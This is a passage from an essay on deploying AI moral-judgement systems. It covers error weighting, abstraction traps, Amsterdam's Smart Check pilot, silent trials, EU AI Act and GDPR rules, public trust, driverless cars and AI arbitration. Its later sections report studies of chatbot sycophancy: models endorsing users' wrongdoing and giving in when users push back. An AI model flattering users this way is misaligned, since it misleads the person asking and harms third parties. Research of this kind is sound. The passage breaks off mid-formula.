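In the example, the employer decided that dismissing a justified complaint was five times as bad as a needless investigation, and the employer bears little of the harm from either error. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, ask of any risk who decides about it, who benefits and who is exposed. Here the employer decides and benefits from quicker handling, while the complainant and the accused are exposed. Douglas and colleagues argue that people who depend on such decisions without a say in them are at risk of domination, even if the decisions turn out well for them.

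They also distinguish harming people from wronging them. A reckless driver who hits nobody does no harm but still wrongs the people put at risk. Similarly, investigators might clear a falsely flagged employee within an hour, with almost no harm to her. If the employer had no right to let software accuse her, it has still wronged her, and no value of f represents that wrong.

Like an overall test score, the total harm doesn't show which groups bear the errors. P does 2,200 units of harm whether its 1,200 false alarms are spread across the workforce or fall mostly on the night cleaners. The type of error can also affect who is harmed. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of software that screens job applications. A wrongly rejected applicant loses the chance of a job, whereas a wrongly accepted one gives the employer a little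 extra work at the interview.

The formula also depends on people following the verdict. Selbst and colleagues report that judges who receive computer-generated risk scores for defendants respond inconsistently. Some may defer to the score, some ignore it, and some depart from it in biased ways. Suppose that managers, tired of false alarms, ignored half of P's flags at random and dismissed those complaints. P's harm would rise from 2,200 units to 11,100. If they trusted Q's rarer flags enough to follow them all, Q would be much safer, even though by the formula P does less harm.

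A right of appeal can reduce the harm an error does, since a false accusation that someone can overturn in a day does less damage than a permanent one. It helps an accused employee, who knows there is something to appeal against, more than a complainant, who may never hear that software screened out her complaint. A right of appeal also doesn't make a system acceptable to the people subject to it. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions, and most of their opposition remained.

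The most basic difficulty is that p, s and t all require a correct answer for every case, and moral questions often lack an agreed one. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) discusses a system that decides whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. If preserving history matters most, leaving the post up is the only permissible option, and removing it is a false alarm. But a designer might give each option a moral score and permit anything that scores above zero. Both options could then be permissible, and removing the photograph would not be an error.

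### Five abstraction traps

Selbst and colleagues trace omissions like these to abstraction, a habit programmers learn early of treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring whatever surrounds it. Their paper is about making software fair, particularly in criminal justice, but people who build moral-judgement systems also fall into the five traps it describes.

The framing trap is failing to model the whole system that has to be fair. A developer might promise that a risk tool will keep racial disparities below some percentage if courts use certain thresholds. That promise means little if judges apply their own thresholds. Likewise, a developer can show that a system gives hospital ethics committees sound advice about stopping treatment, but the patient's outcome depends on how the committee uses that advice, so the test should include the committee.

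People fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a new social context as if nothing important had changed. Selbst and colleagues describe lighting equipment that French engineers designed for West Africa. It failed because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share generators or pay for electricity. A system trained on strangers' opinions of flatmates' quarrels could fail similarly if an employer used it for misconduct complaints. Retraining it on workplace cases would help with the vocabulary but would not account for the employer's duty to hear both sides, a duty that strangers on a forum do not have.

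The formalism trap is believing that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. A measure of outcomes can't capture this difference, which is in the procedure. If a system correctly finds an employee guilty before anyone has heard the employee's side, the verdict counts as a success in the expected-harm formula, but the employee can still reasonably call the process unfair.

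New technology also changes the behaviour and values of the people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. They list seven purposes of punishment, including deterrence, rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people off the streets. A score that predicts reoffending serves mainly the last of these, and judges who see the score every day may come to give that purpose more weight. In the complaints office, staff might learn which phrases set off a flag and write their complaints accordingly. That would change the base rate and the error rates, so the original test results would be out of date.

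The solutionism trap is overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology. The message screen is a simple case, since sending everything unchecked did less harm than either model. Selbst and colleagues are especially wary of building systems where people disagree about the underlying concept or where it is changing, because code locks in one version of it. Many moral questions involve such concepts. But human investigators also have to apply contested concepts, and they may do it worse, so disagreement alone does not show that an employer should leave the job to them.

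### Vagueness about acceptable behaviour

Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* that better definitions will not be enough to escape the formalism trap, because the standards for safe and ethical behaviour are vague. They illustrate this vagueness with an ancient puzzle in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, and no particular grain seems to be the one that turns the heap into something else. In the complaints office, one unwanted invitation to dinner is not harassment and fifty certainly are, but there is no obvious boundary in between. The employer has to choose one before it can count misses or false alarms.

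Dobbe and colleagues connect three philosophical accounts of vagueness to different ways of getting feedback on a system. Epistemicists believe that a vague word has a sharp boundary but people don't know where it is, so more information should help. This view suits preference learning, in which a developer infers what people value from what they choose. Ontic incomparabilists believe that there is no objective boundary and that no single scheme could capture everyone's values. They tend to favour refusal, the outright rejection of an unsuitable system. Semantic indeterminists believe that the boundary depends on how a community uses the word. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with efforts to define and measure equitable outcomes for different groups.

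Dobbe and colleagues find each kind of feedback useful but incomplete. Preference learning works badly where behaviour is hard to observe or where observing it would amount to surveillance. Refusal can stop a bad system, but it is unclear how refusal alone would lead to a better one. Measures of equitable outcomes depend on what "fair" means, which people disagree about. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that the people affected need to deliberate about what the system should do, both while engineers write the formal specification and after the system is in use. People should be able to dissent, propose changes and withdraw, and if they can't reach agreement, not building the system should remain an option.

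The employer must choose where to draw the line whichever account of vagueness is correct, because even if harassment begins at a precise number of invitations, the employer can't discover that number. Deliberation lets employees know who drew the line and why, and ask for it to be moved, although the line is still just as arbitrary for someone who falls just on the wrong side of it.

Dobbe and colleagues suggest resolving in advance only those disagreements that would stop a system from working, and leaving the rest to the people involved. This is harder to apply where people cannot take part or cannot wait. An unconscious patient can neither object nor withdraw, and a family still deliberating about life support has in effect chosen to continue it. A hospital would therefore have to settle in advance what happens when nobody agrees in time.

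### Whether competence can be assessed once

A critic could object that this underestimates a good judge. A sensible person who moves from a school to a hospital notices that more is at stake and takes more care, without needing a new moral education. If a system had moral competence, which Haas and colleagues define as reaching acceptable answers for the right reasons, it should adapt in the same way. Developers could then assess it once, and the setting would be one more fact for it to consider. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes something close to this, a way to measure competence before anyone defines which values the system should follow.

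Recent evidence makes the objection stronger than it would have been in Delphi's time. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 short moral cases about personal relationships, work, institutions and outsiders. They asked eight language models to list the morally relevant features of each case, with and without added clutter such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same for all eight. This is more hopeful than Kilov and colleagues' 2025 result, in which several models did worse than lay people on cluttered cases. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that when leading models wrote criteria for analysing moral cases, they covered 83–89% of the considerations in criteria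 written by people.

The study of cluttered cases measures stability, so a model that overlooked the same consideration both times would score well. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models handle the uncluttered cases properly. The study also could not show what a manager or a doctor would have done with the models' lists, because nobody acted on them. Kierans and colleagues raise a different concern, that researchers in this field often use tests of a model's values as a substitute for testing whether it can apply moral norms.

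Still, much of the objection is right. A hospital doesn't need to establish from scratch that a system can recognise cruelty or a broken promise, and a system that can't is unfit for any setting. A competent system could also ask who will act on its answer, and be more cautious if a doctor will act on it that night. If the employer told it the base rate and how much harm each kind of error does, it could use different thresholds for messages and complaints. In many cases that seem to require separate models, one good model with the right information would be enough.

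But someone has to supply that information, and even a competent judge cannot work all of it out. In many countries, for example, a human judge convicts a defendant only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, but decides an ordinary civil dispute on the balance of probabilities. The difference reflects a view about how serious the two errors are relative to each other, much like a change in f/(m + f). A good judge can apply either standard, but the law determines which one she uses. Her authority over the defendant also comes from the law rather than from her good judgement, and the law provides a higher court that can overturn her decision.

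A system likewise cannot give itself authority over a complaint or create an office to hear appeals, however well it reasons. The costs of errors are a less clear case. A competent system could estimate how long an investigation lasts and how often innocent people resign during one, and it might suggest a fair ratio of m to f. If moral questions have correct answers and the system reliably found them, the critic could ask why anyone should prefer the employees' ratio to the correct one.

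Whether a system should decide how to weigh one kind of error against another depends on whether people are entitled to a say in the risks that others impose on them, even when they would choose less well than the system. Douglas and colleagues' account of domination implies that they are. Someone who cares only about outcomes could disagree, but would still need a way to know that the system's weighting was correct, and tests of moral judgement don't provide one. For now, then, both sides have reason to leave the weighting to people who can be held accountable for it. A general assessment can narrow the choice of systems, but the institution has to test the remaining ones in the setting where it will use them.

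### Assessing a system in its setting

Amsterdam tried to automate part of its welfare checks with a program called Smart Check, which scored applications for benefits. Smart Check did not issue moral verdicts, but the city planned to use its scores to decide whom to investigate, so its mistakes affected people much as false accusations of misconduct do. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives a detailed account, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

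An assessment begins by defining the decision. In the Dutch register of government algorithms, the City of Amsterdam described the output of Smart Check, its system for screening benefit applications, as a label, "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", which an employee would then check. The definition affects the base rate. A council representing benefit recipients objected that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. But Smart Check looked for applications that deserved investigation, and some of those contained honest mistakes. An institution should write down whether it is looking for fraud or for anything that deserves investigation, what follows from a flag and who can appeal. It should also record how serious it considers each type of error, preferably after consulting the people the errors will harm, and what result would make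 it stop using the system.

The next step is to replay past cases and compare the system's verdicts with what happened. Amsterdam had the results of 3,400 earlier investigations. The first version of Smart Check was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the developers reweighted the training data, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Replaying cases is inexpensive and harms nobody, but the records are limited. They show whether suspicion was justified in the cases that were investigated, but not what caseworkers missed in the applications that nobody investigated. Past misconduct decisions also reflect what earlier managers thought, which was not necessarily right.

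The institution can then run the system silently on new cases, while people decide as usual without seeing its verdicts. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this with a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. On past images the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, was 0.90. On new patients it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. No child was harmed, because the doctors hadn't seen the predictions. Much of the drop in performance came from the image files, which were in a different format from those used in training. After Kwong and colleagues corrected this and retrained the model, its AUC on a further group of patients was above 0.90.

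Silent trials are still fairly undeveloped. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical scores, far fewer checked the outputs against what was true of the patients, and there was relatively little discussion of stakeholders. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), there are no formal guidelines for conducting these trials. Moral verdicts are also harder to check, because no later operation or scan will show who was right. One reasonable approach is to have other people review the cases where the system and the human deciders disagree, without telling them which verdict came from the system.

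If the silent run goes well, the institution can release the system in stages. For heart medicine, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* places a small study of how clinicians use the system before a randomised trial against ordinary care. The small study examines how often clinicians override the system and whether they trust it too readily, which the expected-harm formula leaves out. The complaints office could similarly show P's verdicts to a few experienced investigators in one department and count how many flags they ignore.

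After testing Smart Check on past cases, Amsterdam piloted it on live applications while people reviewed the same files. After nearly 1,600 applications, it was flagging more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those who needed investigation. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The official responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city had spent roughly €500,000, but because it had treated the launch as a test, it found the problem before the system had replaced anyone.

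The last step, following the people affected, continues for as long as the system is in use. An institution can't rely on complaints, since people harmed by a miss may not know a system was involved. It has to check a sample of the cases the system passed and look for groups nobody thought of at the start. Journalists found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a difference the city had not examined. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists did this without seeing private records by sending their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only the totals.

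Organisations seem to follow up on the systems they deploy less than they should. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models in routine use. Follow-up also needs to cover whatever the institution does instead of using the system. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. The city promised a report on bias in the human process but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

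## What decides where these systems are used

Whether a moral-judgement system is used in a setting depends largely on who can adopt it, who can block it, and what each stands to gain or lose. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check because its pilot went badly, but people start to rely on many other systems without a pilot, and institutions sometimes keep out systems that might do well.

### Factors that open or close a setting

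A shortage of human judges is one reason to adopt an AI system. If a benefits office takes six months to decide on an application, even a system with obvious faults may look better to its manager than the wait. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a collection of examples for people applying EU law, includes a system that assesses applications for income support and ranks them by priority when an office can't process them all promptly. High fees likewise make AI more attractive to someone who needs a lawyer or a therapist. But a shortage of judges also makes a system harder to supervise, because the office lacks experienced staff to check its verdicts.

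Ease of access matters most when one person can adopt a system alone. Anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot for moral advice at any hour without approval from a committee or regulator, which helps explain why so many people already do. In a hospital, the purchasing department, lawyers and senior doctors may each be able to block a system before it reaches a patient.

A doctor may have to defend her decision whether she follows a system's bad advice or overrules its good advice. If she expects to be held liable either way, she has a reason to keep the system off her ward. Suppliers have a reason to call their products "decision support", since the phrase suggests that the customer is responsible for the decision.

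Some professionals also have duties they cannot delegate. Under official guidance in England and Wales, for example, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. Such rules protect the public, but they can also protect a profession's income, so a profession's refusal to use a system is only weak evidence that the system is unsafe. Professionals also disagree among themselves. Martins Martinho Bessa (2022), in *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, surveyed doctors about AI in healthcare and found four broad views. One group welcomed tools that would free up their time, and another wanted AI that could explain itself so that doctors could keep learning. A third strongly distrusted technology companies and wanted regulation, while the fourth thought ethics was enough to keep the companies in check.

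People can also use a system in ways its makers did not intend, as when visitors to Delphi, a research demonstration, treated it as an advice service. This is almost inevitable with a general-purpose chatbot, since it will answer questions on nearly any subject. These uses can begin without anyone deciding to allow them, so the system may not have been checked for suitability.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

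The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly according to what they are for. It has no category for moral judgement. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the law bans. The closest to moral judgement is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. That ban took effect in February 2025.

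The Act allows high-risk uses, but suppliers will have to manage risks and make human oversight possible. Some institutions that use the systems will also have to assess the effect on people's rights. High-risk uses include many in employment, such as sorting CVs, as well as uses in courts, public benefits and parts of healthcare. If an employer used model P to decide which misconduct complaints to investigate, that use would probably count as high-risk, because the Act covers systems that evaluate workers' behaviour.

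In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explained how the Commission interprets the category. The table shows some of the Commission's examples, taken from *Essential Services* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| Setting | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Drafting a judgment or a small-claims decision | Transcribing a hearing, or assigning cases by judges' workload |
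| Public benefits | Flagging an application so that a case handler checks it for fraud | Telling the case handler the applicant's age |
| Healthcare | Ranking patients in an emergency department | Summarising medical reports for a case handler who also checks the relevant information |

The classification depends mostly on how much the output influences the decision. Smart Check would have been high-risk even though an employee was to review its flags, because a flag exposes an applicant to delay and possible refusal. The Commission does not consider software high-risk if it lists the factual questions missing from a judge's finished draft judgment, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers.

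Some of the boundaries are hard to justify by the harm an error could do. The Commission treats software that sets the price of health insurance as high-risk, but not software that checks whether a customer's claim is valid. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation might well consider the claims software more dangerous. The Act's list of high-risk uses also doesn't mention estimating what an unconscious patient would have wanted. A preference predictor's status would probably depend on whether it counted as a medical device, since AI in regulated products can be high-risk by a separate route.

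As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published the standard on quality management and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

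The delay's effects will outlast the deadline, because a company that puts a recruitment tool on the market before then can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid redesigning their products, even when a redesign would make them better.

The Act also classifies a system by the purpose its supplier intends, which leaves a gap when people use it for something else. A court that adopted a general chatbot to draft judgments would take on a supplier's duties for that use, but the Act puts no such duties on private individuals who use AI in their own lives. When the daughter asks a general chatbot whether to stop her father's treatment, the high-risk rules do not cover the conversation.

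### Decisions made solely by computers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already covers some of these cases. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then usually give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act leave this rule in place.

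An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve automated decisions without reviewing them. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score a bank had used when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a city that refused nearly everyone its software labelled suspicious might not be able to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker sign each refusal.

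Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) later found that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported on 22 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position but the European Parliament had not. The existing rule therefore still applies, and it protects an applicant whose benefits office leaves the decision to software, but not someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then acts on it.

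### Public acceptance of moral judgements from AI

Early research suggested that people did not want machines to make moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants objected to machines making these decisions, even when the results were good. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. To reduce the aversion, Bigman and Gray tried limiting the machine to advice and making it seem more expert. Some of these changes looked promising, but it was hard to eliminate.

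ChatGPT did not exist in 2018, so the participants had to imagine a machine that could discuss a moral problem. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), Myers and Everett still found distrust. Across their four studies, with 2,604 participants in total, people trusted artificial advisers less than human ones. They also distrusted advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice, and they expected AI to be utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser.

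People react differently when nobody tells them who is advising them. In *The moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), one of them at Google DeepMind, showed 230 participants answers to moral scenarios, some by people and some by language models. The participants guessed the source of each answer and rated how far they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly less than 75% of the time and tended to prefer the models' answers, but they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI. That belief may have put them off, or some participants may have attributed answers to AI because they already disliked them. An experiment that randomly labelled answers as human or AI could separate the two explanations.

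In a 2023 study at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues compared ChatGPT's ethical advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the "Ethicist" column in *The New York Times*. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that participants who did not know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Experienced professionals could not tell which advice was more useful. In a further study, people who at first resisted taking advice from the chatbot became more accepting as the researchers showed them how good its reasoning was.

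The result is impressive for a 2023 model, but people's preference for advice doesn't show that the advice is right. Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to the "cultural average" it had found through its broad training, and Terwiesch agreed.

These findings are compatible if people respond separately to who gives the advice, how good it is, and what role the adviser has. Myers and Everett's participants knew which advisers were artificial, so that knowledge could affect their trust. In the blind Wharton comparison, participants judged the advice without knowing its source. Bigman and Gray asked mainly about machines making the decision. Someone could consistently prefer ChatGPT's column to Appiah's, trust it a little less after learning who wrote it, and still refuse to let ChatGPT decide whether their mother stays on a ventilator.

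Distrust of the AI label may fade as people see more good advice, as the later Wharton study suggests. Better advice may do less to reduce objections to machines making decisions, because people can believe a machine has no right to decide, however well it would choose. That would fit the finding that a right of appeal did little to win over benefit recipients. People's stated distrust is also a poor guide to their behaviour, since advice labelled as ChatGPT's still shifted their moral judgements.

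How much acceptance a system needs, and from whom, depends on the setting. A chatbot needs only a willing user, and the partner or colleague the user asks about has no say. A court needs the losing side to obey its rulings and the public to regard them as legitimate. Wharton's 59.6% is therefore good news for a company selling an advice app, but it is little evidence of whether a defendant would accept a sentence written by the same model.

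### Driverless cars

Driverless cars once looked like the setting where engineers would have to program moral verdicts. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked visitors to a website to choose between two outcomes of a crash that a driverless car could not avoid, such as killing an elderly pedestrian or a child. It collected almost 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and younger people over older ones. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

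In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government had already ruled out acting on some of these preferences. Under its rules, a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also rejected trading one victim off against another, although it thought that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. It agreed with the survey's respondents that human life comes before animals and property. In 2021, Germany wrote the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into its law on driverless vehicles, so manufacturers there cannot adopt the survey's preference for the young.

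The popularity of sparing the young does not show that the commission was wrong. The survey describes people's preferences, while the commission was deciding what the state should let a machine do to road users who never agreed to be ranked. But its rule has a drawback, because if a car had to hit either an 80-year-old or a child, many people would think it wrong to treat the two options as equal.

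Vehicle makers have largely avoided trolley problems. A 2022 study by Martins Martinho Bessa compared academic writing on driverless cars with companies' reports. Trolley problems dominated the academic work. The companies' reports alluded to extreme situations in which someone might die, but did not address such dilemmas. The firms seemed to prefer designs with the lowest risk of liability, relying on traffic rules, quick investigations and software that avoids collisions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a similar approach in 2022, when it compared its software's ability to avoid crashes with that of a simulated human driver who never loses concentration.

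The companies' choice is easy to understand. The Moral Machine's cases assume it is certain who will die, but a real car's sensors may not reliably distinguish a tall child from a short adult. If a company programmed its cars to spare the younger person, an older victim's family could also use that as strong evidence in a lawsuit. A car that obeyed the traffic rules and braked as hard as it could would be easier to defend.

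Designing a car to avoid dilemmas of this kind still requires moral judgement. Moving away from a lorry may reduce the danger to the car's passengers but bring the car closer to a cyclist. Over millions of journeys, this manoeuvre affects how many passengers and how many cyclists get hurt. Engineers have to choose how much room the car leaves on each side, and the Moral Machine is little help to them because its respondents chose between certain deaths, not small risks. The companies also differ over how much authority to give the remote operators who can assist a car, so there is no standard for who handles an unusual situation.

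### Courts and arbitration

Law and liability kept one form of moral verdict out of driving. In dispute resolution, the role of similar software depends on where the decision-maker's authority comes from. A judge's authority comes from the state, and a defendant usually has to appear in court. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whose authority comes from the parties' agreement to accept the arbitrator's decision, called an award.

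Many courts have long backlogs and so have good reason to want help from AI, which the AI Act allows judges to use. *Recital 61*, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, states that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital does not impose a duty by itself, however. In its examples, the Commission assumes that some courts will use systems that draft whole decisions in small claims, and it classifies these systems as high-risk without banning them. A judge who adopts a draft unchanged may technically comply while contributing little to the decision.

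Arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both parties have to agree to use it. The system summarises their claims, lets them check the summaries, and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before it becomes final. These disputes suit the software fairly well because the evidence is already in documents and nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying.

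Consent explains much of the difference. Two building firms can accept some risk of a worse award to get a faster, cheaper one, and if they are wrong, they bear most of the loss. A court's ruling can affect people who had no part in the case, because later courts may follow it. The public therefore has a stronger claim to know how a judge reached a decision. However, the parties' agreement would not exempt arbitration from the AI Act, which also treats AI used by arbitrators as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

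Both arrangements keep a human in charge, but the order of work could matter more than the job title. A judge who writes a judgment and then asks software to look for gaps has already formed a view. An arbitrator who starts with a finished draft needs a reason to depart from it, and may not find one if the draft is persuasive. It would help to know how often arbitrators change the result, but a low figure could mean either that the drafts are very good or that the arbitrators are not reading them carefully.

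Consent is also a weaker safeguard when one party has much less power. Some employers and companies put arbitration clauses in the standard contracts that workers and customers sign long before any dispute. Suppose an arbitration service offered AI-drafted awards for claims over unpaid wages. A worker could refuse the AI and ask for a human arbitrator, but would have little choice if a human arbitrator cost more than the wages in dispute.

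## Moral advice to individuals

Personal advice is the setting with the most users, since only the user has to approve the chatbot. In October 2026 the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, published a poll of 2,000 British adults. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026), 21% of them used AI chatbots for personal guidance, rising to 42% among Generation Z. Of these users, 54% found AI more helpful than their family and friends, and 30% found it equally helpful. Ipsos's *Nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice* (2025) reported that 18% had consulted AI about personal problems. The two polls asked different questions, so the difference between their figures is poor evidence of growth.

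Many of these people probably don't think they are asking a moral question. When Anthropic sorted about 38,000 requests for guidance by topic, the largest categories were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and money (11%). Ethics was a separate category outside the top four. But someone who asks whether to report a colleague for padding expenses, or whether to lend a brother money again, is also asking what they ought to do. Anthropic's classifier would probably put the first question under careers and the second under money.

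Religious people appear to be more open than others to moral advice from AI. DeSteno (2026) reports this in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, a *Washington Post* article that draws on his research with Helen Zheng and Liane Young. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) describes two studies of 695 Americans in all, in which both religious belief and religious engagement predicted greater openness to such advice. The main reason it gives is that religious participants were more inclined to seek moral guidance from many sources. They also tended to see AI as having more moral authority. Openness doesn't show how many people actually ask AI for moral advice, and *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (DeRose, 2026) describes those who use AI for religious or spiritual purposes as a small but devoted group.

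### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to email his whole team calling a colleague dishonest. He sent the email after she presented their joint project to the head of department and, he says, took all the credit.

The chatbot has only the user's account of his colleague. He left out that she had two minutes to speak and that his name was on every slide, perhaps because he was too angry to think it mattered. If the chatbot asks no questions, it will judge her from a description that may be quite inaccurate.

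It might reply that the email was unfair. He could then object, list things she has done in the past, and ask again. Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts justify, appeared in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't, so if the man keeps objecting, he may get the answer he wanted. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports a similar pattern from outside researchers at Oxford, who found that refusals and disagreement from Claude were associated with pushback from users.

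Suppose the chatbot tells him that he was right to stand up for himself, and he decides not to apologise. He has to live with the result, since he still works with her. But she is a third party who bears at least as much of it. Her whole team has read his accusation against her, she doesn't know that a chatbot helped him decide whether to withdraw it, and she can't correct the account he gave it. If he had asked a friend from the office instead, the friend might have known her or heard her version the next day.

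Moral advice from AI models may also affect shared norms. A popular model gives similar answers to millions of people, so its poor judgement can mislead far more of them than a friend's could. If it regularly treated public accusations as healthy self-assertion, more people might come to see them as normal. This is still a conjecture, because most experiments have measured individuals over a single session.

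### The verdicts people receive

Besides flattery, a model's advice can be biased towards inaction and towards the answer "no". In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would have better results. In a second study, with 474 participants, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A model with this bias might tell the man "no" when he asks whether he should apologise, and "no" again when he asks whether he should leave things as they are. Cheung and colleagues also found both biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, and traced them to the training that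 turns a language model into a chatbot. Companies have since replaced those models, but research on the problem continues. *OMIT the Action* (2026), for instance, aims to measure omission bias independently of how a question is framed.

The largest study of sycophancy in personal advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. It covered 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from "Am I the Asshole", the forum that supplied much of Delphi's data. This set consisted of 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one exchange quoted by The Decoder, somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors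 to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

People on that forum enjoy telling strangers off, which makes almost any adviser look soft by comparison. But Cheng and colleagues also checked their results against the judgements of paid online workers and reached the same conclusion. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison, in which ordinary participants advised each other in live chats about how much to give to charity. ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed what the other person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. So the difference remains with a newer model and friendlier humans. But keeping some of one's money isn't wrong, so affirmation may have been the right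 response in many of these chats.

Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates are much lower than those of Cheng and colleagues, but the two sets are not comparable because Anthropic's classifier looked for excessive agreement, such as a failure to hold a position under pressure. The differences between topics suggest that Claude is most likely to flatter people when the facts are hardest to check. The figure for spirituality is worrying if religious users are also more inclined to see a chatbot as a moral authority.

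Models have a further weakness on questions that divide people. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, along with 51,776 individual judgements of them. They reworded the dilemmas so that models would be less likely to recognise them, and asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements. For each dilemma they then calculated

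Δ = |P(human) − P(model)|

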